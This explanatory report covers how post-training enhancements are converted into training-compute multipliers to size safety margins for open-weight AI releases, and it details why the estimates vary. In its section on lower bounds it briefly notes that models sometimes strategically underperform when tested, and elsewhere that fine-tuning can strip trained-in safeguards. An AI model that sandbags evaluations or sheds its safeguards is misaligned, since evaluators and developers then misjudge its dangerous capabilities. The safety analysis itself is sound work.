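# Compute-equivalent gains from post-training enhancements as a basis for open-release margins

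## What a post-release margin is and why training compute is used to size it

A post-release margin, also called a safety buffer or safety margin, is the gap a developer keeps between an AI model's abilities at release and the level of ability the developer considers dangerous. Developers need this gap because people keep improving a model after its release by teaching it to use tools, finding better prompts, or building software that guides it through long tasks. One candidate unit for measuring the gap is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

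### How developers build, run and release a model

Most of a large model's general knowledge comes from pre-training, when developers train it on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training runs that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP). *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), the study behind the idea of a compute-based margin, uses an estimate of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year.

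Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, chosen set of data, such as radiological images for a model that will assist doctors. Inference is running the finished model, as when a user asks it to plan a trip, and it uses compute with every request. Scaffolding is software around the model, such as AutoGPT, a popular 2023 program that prompts GPT-4 to break a goal into sub-tasks, store them in memory and work through them.

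Davidson and colleagues define a "post-training enhancement" as any technique that improves a model after its initial development. They sort these techniques into scaffolding and four other kinds. Tool enhancements teach a model to use tools such as a web browser. Prompting enhancements change the input text, for instance by adding a solved example. Solution-choice methods generate many answers and submit the best, and data enhancements supply better material for fine-tuning.

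Training a model produces a large set of numbers called its weights. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests, as Anthropic does with Claude, or it can publish the weights. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, both from 2025, are open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run.

A capability threshold is the test result at which a developer treats a model as dangerous and requires safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set one such threshold at a 50 per cent success rate on a list of tasks a model would need to master to copy itself and survive without human help. Later versions, up to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), have replaced the 2023 version.

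### Why a test at release gives only a lower bound

The result of a capability test depends on the testers as well as on the weights. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) notes that providers test with their own prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning budget, and that a third party with better software or more computing power can get more out of the same model. It also notes that models sometimes underperform strategically when tested. A success therefore shows that a model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the prompt was poor. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, treats any capability claim that omits the test conditions as a claim about a test configuration. Anthropic conceded in its 2023 policy that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do.

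GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, illustrates how much a model can improve later. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned it to judge whether a proposed answer to a maths word problem was correct, then had it write 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one it rated highest. With this procedure, a version with 6 billion parameters outscored a version with 175 billion that had only ordinary fine-tuning. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the extra training used about 0.05 per cent of the pre-training compute. In the same year Nakano and colleagues taught GPT-3 to answer questions with a web browser, using about 0.01 per cent. An evaluator in 2020 could not have looked up either method. Both teams worked at OpenAI, which did not publish the weights, but outsiders could have done the same if it had.

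Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning for an enhancement typically took less than 1 per cent of the pre-training compute, a small enough fraction that many people could afford to improve a model later. They estimated GPT-4's compute cost at around $50 million, of which 1 per cent is $500,000 and 0.01 per cent is $5,000. Their figures leave out human labour, which can cost more than the compute. One maths technique in their survey relied on 800,000 hand-made labels, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds a label.

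### What a developer loses by publishing the weights

If a customer finds a way to make a hosted model dangerous, the host can respond. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists five options, which are monitoring usage, limiting the rate of requests, revoking access, updating safeguards and discontinuing the model. None of these works on a downloaded copy. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can take an open model down, and Bengio and colleagues regard this as a real barrier for casual misusers, but anyone who already has a copy keeps it. A developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people install it. Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards that the developer trained in.

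Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if the company discovered that testers had underestimated a model already on the market, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. An open-weight developer has no equivalent option. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for developers to retest whenever post-training methods, tools or agent capabilities change. Once weights are in circulation, retesting can warn the people who would have to defend against misuse, but it comes too late to change the decision to release.

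Davidson and colleagues thought that developers might need a smaller margin if they monitored how people used a model and cut off risky enhancements. Their examples, such as inspecting requests and limiting access, all require the developer to host the model. With an open release, the margin has to account in advance for enhancements that a host could cut off later. Hosting doesn't guarantee this control, since a closed model's weights can be stolen, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

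A wide margin also has drawbacks, because holding back a model's weights prevents people from adapting it to a neglected language or running it on their own machines without sending private data to anyone. Some also object that holding back one model achieves little when similar ones are already available. This comparison is usually called "marginal risk", and the narrowing gap between open and closed models gives the objection some force. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts that, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Bengio and colleagues reply that small increases from successive releases can add up to a large one. In addition, an enhancement that helps every model equally raises what all of them can do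 without changing the comparison between them, so a release that looks harmless by comparison can still cross an absolute threshold later.

### Two allowances in one margin

A margin includes two separate allowances, which are often treated as one. The first covers the elicitation gap, the difference between the performance testers got from a model and what they would have gotten with the best methods available that day. If they used a bare prompt when a good agent scaffold already existed, their score is too low, and they can correct it by testing again with the scaffold. The second covers methods that nobody has invented yet. Developers can't measure the gains from these on release day, so they can only forecast them, and the forecast should grow with the time that the weights stay in use.

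In its 2023 policy, Anthropic decided whether a model needed stronger safeguards based on what the model could do immediately or after post-training work costing less than 1 per cent of the total training cost, using only the best techniques the company knew of at the time. The policy covered later techniques in a passage on theft. Anthropic saw a small probability that a stolen model could survive and spread after new post-training advances, and found the size of those advances hard to estimate. It planned to re-evaluate its own models every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

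Even closing the elicitation gap has no natural end point. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target at as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out, but notes that some further improvement is always possible and leaves open how much effort is enough. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary route to compliance with the AI Act, requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, such as scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A developer who meets that requirement narrows the elicitation gap but still has no allowance for methods developed later.

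Separating the enhancements used in testing from those that were not avoids counting the same gain twice. If testers gave a model a browser and an agent scaffold, the benefit is already in the score, and a margin that adds it again is too wide. If they did not, the margin has to cover the browser, the scaffold and whatever arrives later. The enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed all existed by 2023. For a model tested without them, their gains indicate how far the tests understated its capabilities, a gap that better testing would close. Using those gains to estimate the effect of future inventions assumes that the next few years will resemble the last few.

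### Why training compute makes an attractive unit

If a new prompt raises a model's score by 10 points on a maths test and a search tool raises it by 10 points on a knowledge quiz, a developer can't tell from the scores alone which gain is larger. There are hundreds of benchmarks, and some measure perplexity (how much a text surprises the model, where lower is better) rather than correct answers. To compare enhancements, Davidson and colleagues asked how much more training compute the model would have needed to reach the same score without the enhancement. Their "compute-equivalent gain" is the ratio of that compute to the amount actually used in training.

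The conversion is possible because scores tend to rise with the logarithm of training compute. Over a middle range, each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same number of points:

S ≈ a + b · log₁₀ C

Here S is the score, C is the training compute, a is a constant and b is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute. A gain of Δ points is then equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(Δ/b). The 10-point gain is equivalent to about 3.2 times the compute on a test where b is 20, and 100 times the compute where b is 5. The straight line is an approximation, and Davidson and colleagues considered some of the multipliers they derived from it implausibly high.

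Training compute is also a practical unit because a developer knows roughly how much it used, and regulators already rely on it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk. However, the experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* warned that this threshold may soon cover hundreds of models and no longer single out the most advanced. Researchers also express progress in chips and algorithms as multiples of compute, so using the same unit for post-training improvement would let them compare its pace with progress in those areas.

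A compute-equivalent gain doesn't show how broadly an enhancement improves a model. More pre-training tends to raise performance across many tasks, while an enhancement often helps in one. If a calculator improves a model's arithmetic as much as five times the training compute would, the model is not equivalent to one trained with five times the compute, and Davidson and colleagues warn against reading the ratio that way. Narrow gains still matter for a safety margin because they can be dangerous in some fields. In 2023, for example, Boiko and colleagues connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and had it plan and run chemical syntheses.

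### Where the proposal came from

Anthropic already had a buffer measured in compute before the 2023 study appeared. Its September 2023 policy set evaluations to trigger while a model was still a factor of six below the level of real concern in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods), and it scheduled a test at every fourfold increase. This was meant to keep a training run from passing a threshold between tests. Anthropic added that higher safety levels might need a more conservative buffer to account for how fast post-training techniques develop.

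In December 2023 Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Pablo Villalobos and Guillem Bas published the survey. It appears to be the first work both to measure post-training gains as multiples of training compute and to recommend a safety buffer against future gains. Most of the gains they could estimate were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute. They credited the buffer to Anthropic and did not propose a size for it.

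The paper gives no formula connecting the size of a buffer to training compute. Its examples of how a buffer might work in practice involve pass marks. A developer could lower the success rate at which a task counts as passed, or the number of tasks a model must pass before the developer credits it with a capability. For further research, the paper proposes tracking how the compute-equivalent gain from the best enhancements grows over time, which it says would inform the design of buffers. Epoch AI's short summary, published under the paper's own title, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, puts more weight on forecasting and recommends restricting capabilities that developers project will become dangerous as enhancements improve.

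Turning that recommendation into a number takes several steps. Someone has to measure how many points an enhancement adds to a model's score, then convert the points into a multiplier on training compute. People will add more than one enhancement to a released model, so the multipliers must then be combined, and Davidson and colleagues suspected that the combined gain falls well below their product. The combined figure covers only today's methods, so a developer must project it over the years people will use the weights. Finally, the developer must convert the projected multiplier into a distance below a dangerous-capability threshold, in the units of the test that defines the threshold.

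## How an enhancement's benefit is turned into a training-compute multiplier

Davidson and colleagues work out the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) in four steps. They start from the score p of a plain model trained with compute C. They then take the score p* of the same model with the enhancement added, and estimate C′, the training compute at which a plain model would reach p* without help. The last step divides the second amount of compute by the first:

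CEG = C′ / C

The definition assumes that developers train the plain models compute-optimally, so that C and C′ are the smallest amounts of compute that reach their respective scores. If developers waste compute on the plain models, for instance by training a very large model on too little text, C′ comes out too high and the enhancement looks better than it is. Davidson and colleagues also assume that the extra compute goes into general pre-training rather than training on the test's subject.

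An enhancement's multiplier can be defined as how much more training compute a plain model would need to match the enhanced one. An equally valid definition is how much less training compute an enhanced model needs to match a plain one. The two agree only if the enhancement is worth the same multiple at every model size. The first definition fits a post-release margin better, because a released model's weights are fixed and the developer wants to know how far an enhancement could improve the model.

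The hard part is estimating C′, because it is usually the training compute of a model that nobody has trained. Davidson and colleagues took scores from papers published between 2020 and 2023 and ran no experiments of their own. The papers tested models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, which newer models have long since replaced. Davidson and colleagues used one of three methods to estimate C′, depending on which scores a paper reported.

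### Lower bounds from a small model that beats a larger one

Suppose a small model with an enhancement outscores a plain model trained with 20 times as much compute. If plain models' scores rise with compute, a plain model would need more than 20 times the small model's compute to match the small model's score, so the enhancement's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is greater than 20. The comparison works best when the two models differ only in size, training data volume and the enhancement.

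Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) supplied one such pair in *Toolformer*. They taught GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, to call a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search engine and a question-answering system while it wrote. GPT-J inserted possible tool calls into ordinary web text. The researchers ran those calls, kept the ones whose results made the next words easier to predict, and fine-tuned the model on the text with those calls included.

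The resulting model, Toolformer, scored 40.4 per cent on a set of maths word problems called ASDiv, where the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 14.0. It also won on two other maths sets, on completing factual statements and on questions about dates. Davidson and colleagues put the training compute of GPT-J at 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP and that of GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10^23:

3.1 × 10^23 / 1.5 × 10^22 ≈ 20.7

They therefore recorded a CEG above 20. Where developers have not published a compute figure, the study often estimates it with a rule of thumb of about 6 FLOP per parameter per training token (a word or word fragment). GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

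Toolformer's estimated gain was smaller on other tasks. In open question answering, it scored 48.8 per cent on the TriviaQA benchmark, compared with 65.9 per cent for GPT-3, so that comparison gives no lower bound on the gain. It beat OPT, a 66-billion-parameter model from Meta that took about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which implies a gain above 7. In translation, Davidson and colleagues saw no significant improvement and put the gain at 1.

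The maths verifier described earlier gives a cleaner comparison, because both models belong to the GPT-3 family. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. With the full set of 7,500 training problems, the 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier beat the 175-billion-parameter one, but the verifier did not help with small training sets. Every GPT-3 model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so training compute is proportional to parameters, and the larger model used about 29 times as much (175 / 6). Cobbe and colleagues describe a 30-fold increase in model size. Davidson and colleagues report a CEG above 26, which is the result if the smaller model has 6.7 billion parameters, the size they use for a small GPT-3 model elsewhere in their paper.

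Lower bounds of this kind depend on which model sizes a laboratory happened to train. Google trained PaLM with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, all on the same 780 billion tokens, so a comparison with the largest model can give a bound of about 9 (540 against 62) or at most 67 (540 against 8). Chain-of-thought prompting uses worked examples to lead the model to write out its reasoning. On two maths benchmarks, it improved PaLM 62B by more than scaling up to 540 billion parameters did, which gives a bound of 9. On a puzzle about joining letters, it improved PaLM 8B by more than scaling up to 540 billion did, which gives a bound of 67. Few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples before the question, has a bound of 26 on the language-understanding benchmark SuperGLUE because GPT-3 came in sizes of 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The figures 9 and 26 therefore don't show that few-shot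 prompting is the stronger method.

When two models were trained on different amounts of text, the compute ratio must account for training tokens as well as parameters. Li and colleagues built AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming competitions, and added six techniques to its training and to the way it chose which programs to submit. With all six, a model with 284 million parameters solved 7.5 per cent of problems, against 6.7 per cent for a model without them that had 1.1 billion. The larger model was also trained on more tokens, 590 billion against 354 billion, so the compute ratio is (1.1 billion × 590 billion) / (284 million × 354 billion), or about 6.

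The bound is least reliable where the compute figures are guesses. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduced LATS, a scaffold that generates several candidate programs, runs them against tests the model has written, and uses the results to choose which one to develop further. GPT-3.5 with LATS solved 83.8 per cent of the Python programming problems in HumanEval, and GPT-4 without it solved 80.1 per cent. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so Davidson and colleagues used common estimates of 2 × 10^24 FLOP for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which gave a CEG above 10.

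### Point estimates from a near tie

If the small enhanced model scores just below the larger unenhanced one, Davidson and colleagues accept the compute ratio as a rough point estimate, provided the shortfall is small compared with the range of scores that scaling produces.

Davidson and colleagues based their estimate of Orca's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on a rough match in performance. Orca is a 13-billion-parameter model that Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned in 2023 on detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It roughly matched ChatGPT across a broad range of tests. Nobody outside OpenAI knew ChatGPT's training compute, so Davidson and colleagues assumed that it lay between GPT-3's and a tenth of GPT-4's. That range is 4 to 24 times Orca's 8.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and its geometric midpoint gives a CEG of about 10.

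When an enhanced model scores slightly below a larger plain model, the ratio of their training compute is strictly an upper bound on the enhancement's gain. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes Minerva, a family of Google maths models made by training the three PaLM models further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, with the formulas left intact. Minerva 62B scored 52.4 per cent on GSM8K, while the plain PaLM 540B, which used about nine times the compute, scored 56.5. The gain from the extra training must therefore be below 9. Davidson and colleagues drew that conclusion, and they estimated a gain of 5 by fitting a curve to the same scores.

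### Point estimates from a fitted curve

A researcher who has scores for plain models of several sizes can fit a curve f from compute to score and find the compute at which the curve reaches the enhanced score, p*. Then CEG = f⁻¹(p*) / C. If f is a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, this reduces to the earlier formula, 10^(Δ/b). Davidson and colleagues ask for plain models at three or more scales before using this method.

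They relaxed that rule for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which compared two ways of training a verifier on MATH, a set of competition problems. Under outcome supervision the verifier learns only whether the final answer was right, while under process supervision it learns which steps of the solution were right. For a controlled comparison, the researchers used small models pre-trained with roughly 200 times less compute than GPT-4 and had a large verifier trained on human labels grade the steps.

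Process supervision raised the small models' score by about 8 points over outcome supervision. Davidson and colleagues then needed to know how much compute 8 points were worth. The outcome-supervised system scored 52 per cent with the small models and 72 per cent at GPT-4's scale, so a 200-fold increase in compute had bought 20 points. On a straight line, 8 points would cost

200^(8/20) ≈ 8.3

times the compute, which they report as a CEG of about 8. Put the other way, the slope b is 20 / log₁₀ 200, or 8.7 points per tenfold increase, and 10^(8/8.7) gives the same answer. Two points always lie on a straight line, so this calculation can't reveal whether the true relationship bends.

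LATS scored 71 on HotPotQA, a set of questions whose answers require several Wikipedia passages, against 32 for ReAct, an earlier agent method. GPT-4 scores 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 on the same benchmark and used an estimated ten times as much training compute. At that rate, the 39-point gain from LATS converts to a training-compute multiplier of 10^(39/15), or about 400. The gain is more than twice the 15-point gap used for the conversion, and the agent was told after each answer whether it was correct. Davidson and colleagues called the estimate very uncertain and left it out of their summary table.

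The three plain PaLM models that Minerva was built on scored 1.5, 4.4 and 8.8 per cent on MATH, a rise of about four points per tenfold increase in compute. Minerva 8B scored 14.1 per cent, 12.6 points above plain PaLM 8B, which at that rate is equivalent to a little over 1,000 times the compute. The fit by Davidson and colleagues gives 1,700. Minerva 8B beat PaLM 540B, which shows directly that the gain is above 67, but the figure of 1,700 is right only if the trend continues to a model 25 times larger than any PaLM that Google trained. When Minerva 8B also answered each question many times and submitted the most common answer (majority voting), it scored 25.4 per cent, and the fitted gain rose to 1.2 million.

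On the science and engineering questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, PaLM gained about 20 points per tenfold increase, and the same fine-tuning gave a CEG of 5. A shallow slope makes the CEG very sensitive to small changes in score. Cobbe and colleagues ran into this problem in 2021. They extended their own fine-tuning trend to an 80 per cent solve rate on GSM8K and estimated that it would take a model with 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times the size of GPT-3. They called the extrapolation naive.

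### The published figures

This condensed version of the 2023 study's summary table covers all five types of enhancement. Costs are relative to the pre-training compute and to the running cost of the model without the enhancement.

| Type | Enhancement | CEG | One-time cost | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | >20 on facts, maths and dates | ~0.1% | 1× |
| Tools | WebGPT (web browser) | >13 on question answering | ~0.01% | 1× |
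| Tools | Memory retrieval (looks up similar text) | >43 on one dataset, lower on others | <3.3% | <1.1× |
| Prompting | Few-shot prompting | >26 on SuperGLUE, lower elsewhere | 0 | 5–50× |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | >9 on many benchmarks | 0 | 10× |
| Scaffolding | Tree of Thoughts (searches over reasoning steps) | none | 0 | 100× |
| Scaffolding | Parsel (splits a program into functions) | none | not given | not given |
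| Scaffolding | LATS agent | >10 on HumanEval | 0 | ~80× |
| Solution choice | Verifier | >26 on maths | ~0.05% | 200× |
| Solution choice | Verifier with process supervision | ~8 on maths | ~0.001% | 1× |
| Solution choice | AlphaCode techniques | ~6 on coding | ~0.45% | <2× |
| Data | Minerva | ~5 on STEM, >67 on maths | ~10% | 1× |
| Data | Minerva with majority voting | >6 on STEM, >2,000 on maths | ~10% | >16× on STEM, >64× on maths |
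| Data | Orca | ~10 on a range of benchmarks | ~2.5% | 1× |
| Data | Self-written coding puzzles | >22 on coding | ~0.04% | 1× |
| Data | InstructGPT | >3,900 on instruction following, >130 on some benchmarks, none on many | ~0.31% | 1× |

Davidson and colleagues refer to 14 examples in one place and 13 CEG estimates in another, while their table has 16 rows. The 14 examples may be the rows that have a CEG, which excludes Tree of Thoughts and Parsel. The 13 estimates may count Minerva, which fills two of those rows, only once.

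The two rows of the table without a CEG lack one because the data needed to estimate it were missing. Parsel, for example, solved 25.5 per cent of a set of coding problems where earlier systems had solved at most 14.5 per cent, but nobody had reported how plain models of different sizes performed on them. The table omits other scaffolds, including AutoGPT and the chemistry system of Boiko and colleagues. A bare language model can't operate laboratory equipment however much compute goes into training it, so there is no C′ to estimate for the chemistry system. The study therefore has no multiplier for one of its clearest examples of a dangerous enhancement.

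When several pairs of models qualified on a benchmark, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest CEG. This is reasonable for lower bounds taken at the same model size, since a gain above 26 is also above 9. To limit the effect of choosing the highest value, they compared against the strongest plain baseline available and, when they wanted the gain from a single enhancement, discarded pairs that mixed several. They reported only the benchmarks they considered most representative, and left out tests of fairness or safety and tests graded by another language model. Even so, many entries record the best result among several benchmarks. A developer who set a margin using Toolformer's CEG of 20 would be using its gain on the tasks its tools suited best.

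The rows also differ in their baselines. WebGPT's figure of 13 measures the benefit of giving the model eight times as many human demonstrations of web browsing, which improved it more than increasing its size from 13 to 175 billion parameters. The coding-puzzle figure compares a model that had practised on puzzles it wrote itself with models that had no coding practice, and Davidson and colleagues expect a smaller gain over a stronger baseline. Process supervision and the AlphaCode techniques improved systems that already used other enhancements.

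Two of the largest entries are larger than any direct comparison could show. One of them, the figure of more than 2,000 for Minerva with majority voting, must come from the fitted curve, because the PaLM models span only a 67-fold range of training compute. Although the figure is given as a lower bound, it depends on the straight-line fit being right.

The 3,900 for InstructGPT is a product. OpenAI's researchers, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), first fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations. They then trained it further to earn high ratings from a second model, which had learned to predict human preferences. Human judges preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Davidson and colleagues read the two stages off the same preference data separately. Fine-tuning on demonstrations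 added more than a 30-fold increase in size would have, and the preference training added more than a further 130-fold increase:

30 × 130 = 3,900

No one could check this directly, because OpenAI had no plain model 3,900 times the size of its smallest, and it is doubtful that separate gains multiply in this way. A footnote in the same passage gives 4 × 130 = 520 instead. OpenAI had also trained the model for the same quality that the judges were scoring. On three standard benchmarks, one for truthfulness and two for summarising, the small model beat the large one and so had a CEG above 130, but on most others the training brought little or no improvement.

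### What the enhancements cost to add and to run

Davidson and colleagues measured the one-time compute overhead by dividing the compute used in fine-tuning by the compute used in pre-training. Toolformer's fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps, each on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens. By the rule of thumb, this took about 10^19 FLOP, or roughly 0.1 per cent of GPT-J's pre-training compute. For the verifier, they counted 100 solutions of about 200 tokens for each of 7,500 problems. This gives 150 million tokens, or 0.05 per cent of the 300 billion used in pre-training.

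In eleven of the fifteen rows with a one-time cost, that cost is below 1 per cent, and in four of those eleven it is zero because the method needs no training. The other four rows are memory retrieval at no more than 3.3 per cent, Orca at 2.5 per cent, and the two Minerva rows at 10 per cent. The Minerva figure comes from comparing about 710,000 chip-hours of further training with 7.4 million for PaLM.

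Lewkowycz and colleagues trained their largest model on 26 billion further tokens, about 3 per cent of PaLM's 780 billion, and their smallest on 164 billion, about 21 per cent. The compute-equivalent gain above 67 comes from the smallest model, which beat PaLM 540B. A developer who assumed that outsiders would use no more than 1 per cent of pre-training compute on a released model would not have anticipated that gain.

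The compute needed to run the enhanced model varies much more. It doesn't change in seven rows. The verifier multiplies it by 200, which fits 100 attempts at each problem plus a rating of each attempt by a model of the same size. LATS produces five candidates in each of eight rounds and calls the model twice for every candidate, once to write it and once to reflect on it, so the multiple is 5 × 8 × 2 = 80. Chain-of-thought prompting uses up to 10 times as much compute because the written reasoning can be ten times as long as the answer. The online summary by Davidson and colleagues gives the highest multiple as about 100, although the paper's table reaches 200.

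Some of the low inference-compute multiples are relative to baselines that already use a lot of compute. Process supervision does not increase a verifier's inference compute, but in Lightman and colleagues' small-scale experiment the verifier was already choosing among 500 solutions to each problem. The AlphaCode techniques less than double the inference compute of a system that was already writing 1,000 candidate programs per problem.

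An enhancement that makes each answer cost 200 times as much is a serious problem for a company serving millions of users, but not for someone who needs a dangerous question answered once, because a single answer still costs almost nothing compared with training. Davidson and colleagues make a similar distinction between demonstrating a capability and deploying it widely.

Using more compute to run a model can also substitute for training compute. With AlphaCode's other techniques in place, a 300-million-parameter model that generated 1 million candidate solutions per problem beat a 9-billion-parameter model that generated 1,000. Generating 1,000 times as many candidates therefore helped more than a 100-fold increase in training compute.

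Other methods stop benefiting from extra samples sooner. In the experiments of Cobbe and colleagues, the verifier's results improved up to about 400 candidates and then declined, probably because a larger pool contained more wrong answers that the verifier rated highly. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that majority voting on MATH reached 97 per cent of its eventual accuracy with 64 answers. A compute multiplier for a method that samples many answers therefore holds only for a stated number of samples, and anyone basing a margin on it has to assume how much inference compute an attacker will use on each attempt.

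## Why the multipliers vary so widely

Davidson and colleagues estimated that Minerva's extra maths training was equivalent to 5 times the training compute on one benchmark and 1,700 times on another. Some of the difference comes from the tests themselves, since extra practice with competition algebra may add little elsewhere. Much of it comes from converting score gains into compute, which magnifies small differences in how quickly models without the extra training improve with scale.

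### How the slope changes the multiplier

In logarithms, the straight-line formula for the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) divides the points an enhancement adds by the points that plain models gain per tenfold increase in compute:

log₁₀ CEG = Δ / b

Halving b doubles the exponent, which squares the CEG. Doubling b halves the exponent, which reduces the CEG to its square root.

Process supervision's CEG of about 8 is calculated from its 8-point gain and the 20 points that a 200-fold increase in compute added to the verifier's score. If the extra compute had added only 10 points, the CEG would have been 200^(8/10), or about 69. If it had added 40 points, the CEG would have been 2.9. Even a 5-point error in the larger system's score would change the result. The CEG would have been 17 if that system had scored 67 per cent instead of 72, and 5.4 if it had scored 77.

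The effect is most extreme where plain models barely improve with scale. For an enhancement that adds 5 points, the CEG depends on the slope as follows:

| Points that plain models gain per tenfold increase in compute | CEG of a 5-point gain |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 10 |
| 2 | about 320 |
| 1 | 100,000 |

Every row describes the same improvement, which on a 100-question test is five more correct answers. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a high CEG may mean only that extra training compute does little to raise scores on the test used.

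Comparing a small enhanced model directly with a larger plain one has the same problem. Where b is 1, a plain model with 20 times the compute scores only 1.3 points higher than the smaller one, so any enhancement that adds 2 points has a CEG "above 20".

### The same enhancement on different tests

Beyond the best results in its summary table, the study's fuller figures show how far the estimates for a single enhancement can differ:

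| Enhancement | Highest CEG | CEG on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | >26 (SuperGLUE) | about 2 (PhysicalQA, CoQA) |
| Memory retrieval | 43 (Wikitext103) | 8 to 17 (C4), almost no gain (Curation Corpus, LAMBADA) |
| Chain of thought | >67 (joining letters) | about 9 (two maths sets), 1.2 to 2 (seven tests with other models) |
| Minerva fine-tuning | 1,700 (MATH) | 67 (OCWCourses), 5 (GSM8K), 5 (MMLU science questions) |
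| Minerva with majority voting | 1,200,000 (MATH) | 2,400 (OCWCourses), 12 (MMLU science questions), 6 (GSM8K) |

Majority voting multiplies Minerva's CEG by about 700 on MATH and by 1.2 on GSM8K. Taken literally, Minerva's CEG on MATH with voting means that a plain PaLM 8B would need 1.2 million times its training compute to answer a quarter of the problems correctly. That is about 4.5 × 10^28 FLOP, more than 2,000 times GPT-4's estimated training compute. Epoch AI, which published its own CEG estimates in 2025, calls the compute implied by a very large CEG potentially fictional, because there isn't enough text to support such a training run.

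The multipliers also depend on the choice to fit a straight line. A percentage score can't go below 0 or above 100, so scores tend to follow an S-curve, which is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. PaLM's three MATH scores, all below 9 per cent, lie near the bottom, where the slope may understate the later gains from more compute. An S-curve from 0 to 100 per cent, fitted to the same three scores, gives a CEG of about 200 for Minerva's fine-tuning and about 1,000 with majority voting. Both are far below the straight-line estimates, but three scores are too few to choose between the two fits.

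Epoch AI used an S-curve to estimate the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. On GPQA diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, it estimated that the gain of OpenAI's o1 over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, was equivalent to about 9 times the compute. Across several OpenAI and Anthropic models and three tests, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The gain still varied between tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest allowance for reasoning, it was four times as high on a mock maths olympiad paper as on GPQA diamond. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10 per cent of the benchmarks that Epoch AI tracked.

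The estimated CEG of chain-of-thought prompting depends heavily on the choice of plain models. After estimating a CEG of about 9 from PaLM, Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate in an appendix, using scores that Anthropic researchers had published in 2023 for models with 52 billion and 175 billion parameters. On seven of the eight tests, the CEG fell between 1.2 (MMLU) and 2 (HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the best ending for a passage). They said the figures were lower because most of the tests involved less mathematical or symbolic reasoning, and because the Anthropic models had probably trained on a more suitable amount of text for their size than PaLM had.

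On the eighth test, a set of algebra word problems called AQuA, chain of thought raised the smaller model's score but produced a CEG of 0.05, nominally equivalent to a 95 per cent cut in training compute. Without chain of thought, the 175-billion-parameter model had scored lower than the 52-billion-parameter one, which made the slope negative and turned a positive gain into a CEG below 1. Davidson and colleagues called the result meaningless. On the same test, chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

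### Which way each error pushes

Several of the largest plain models had too little training text for their size, which makes the CEG too high. Davidson and colleagues use a rule of thumb that the best number of training tokens is about twice the square root of the training compute in FLOP. For PaLM 540B's training compute, that is about 3.2 trillion tokens, but Google used 780 billion. GPT-3 also had about a quarter of the text it should have had under this rule. Models trained with the same compute on more text would have scored higher, so the plain curve is too flat and overstates the compute needed to match an enhancement.

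Training the small model on too much text makes the CEG estimate too low, because its developer could have reached the same score with less compute. PaLM 8B was trained on about twice the recommended amount, but Davidson and colleagues still concluded that comparing it with PaLM 540B overestimated the CEG of chain of thought.

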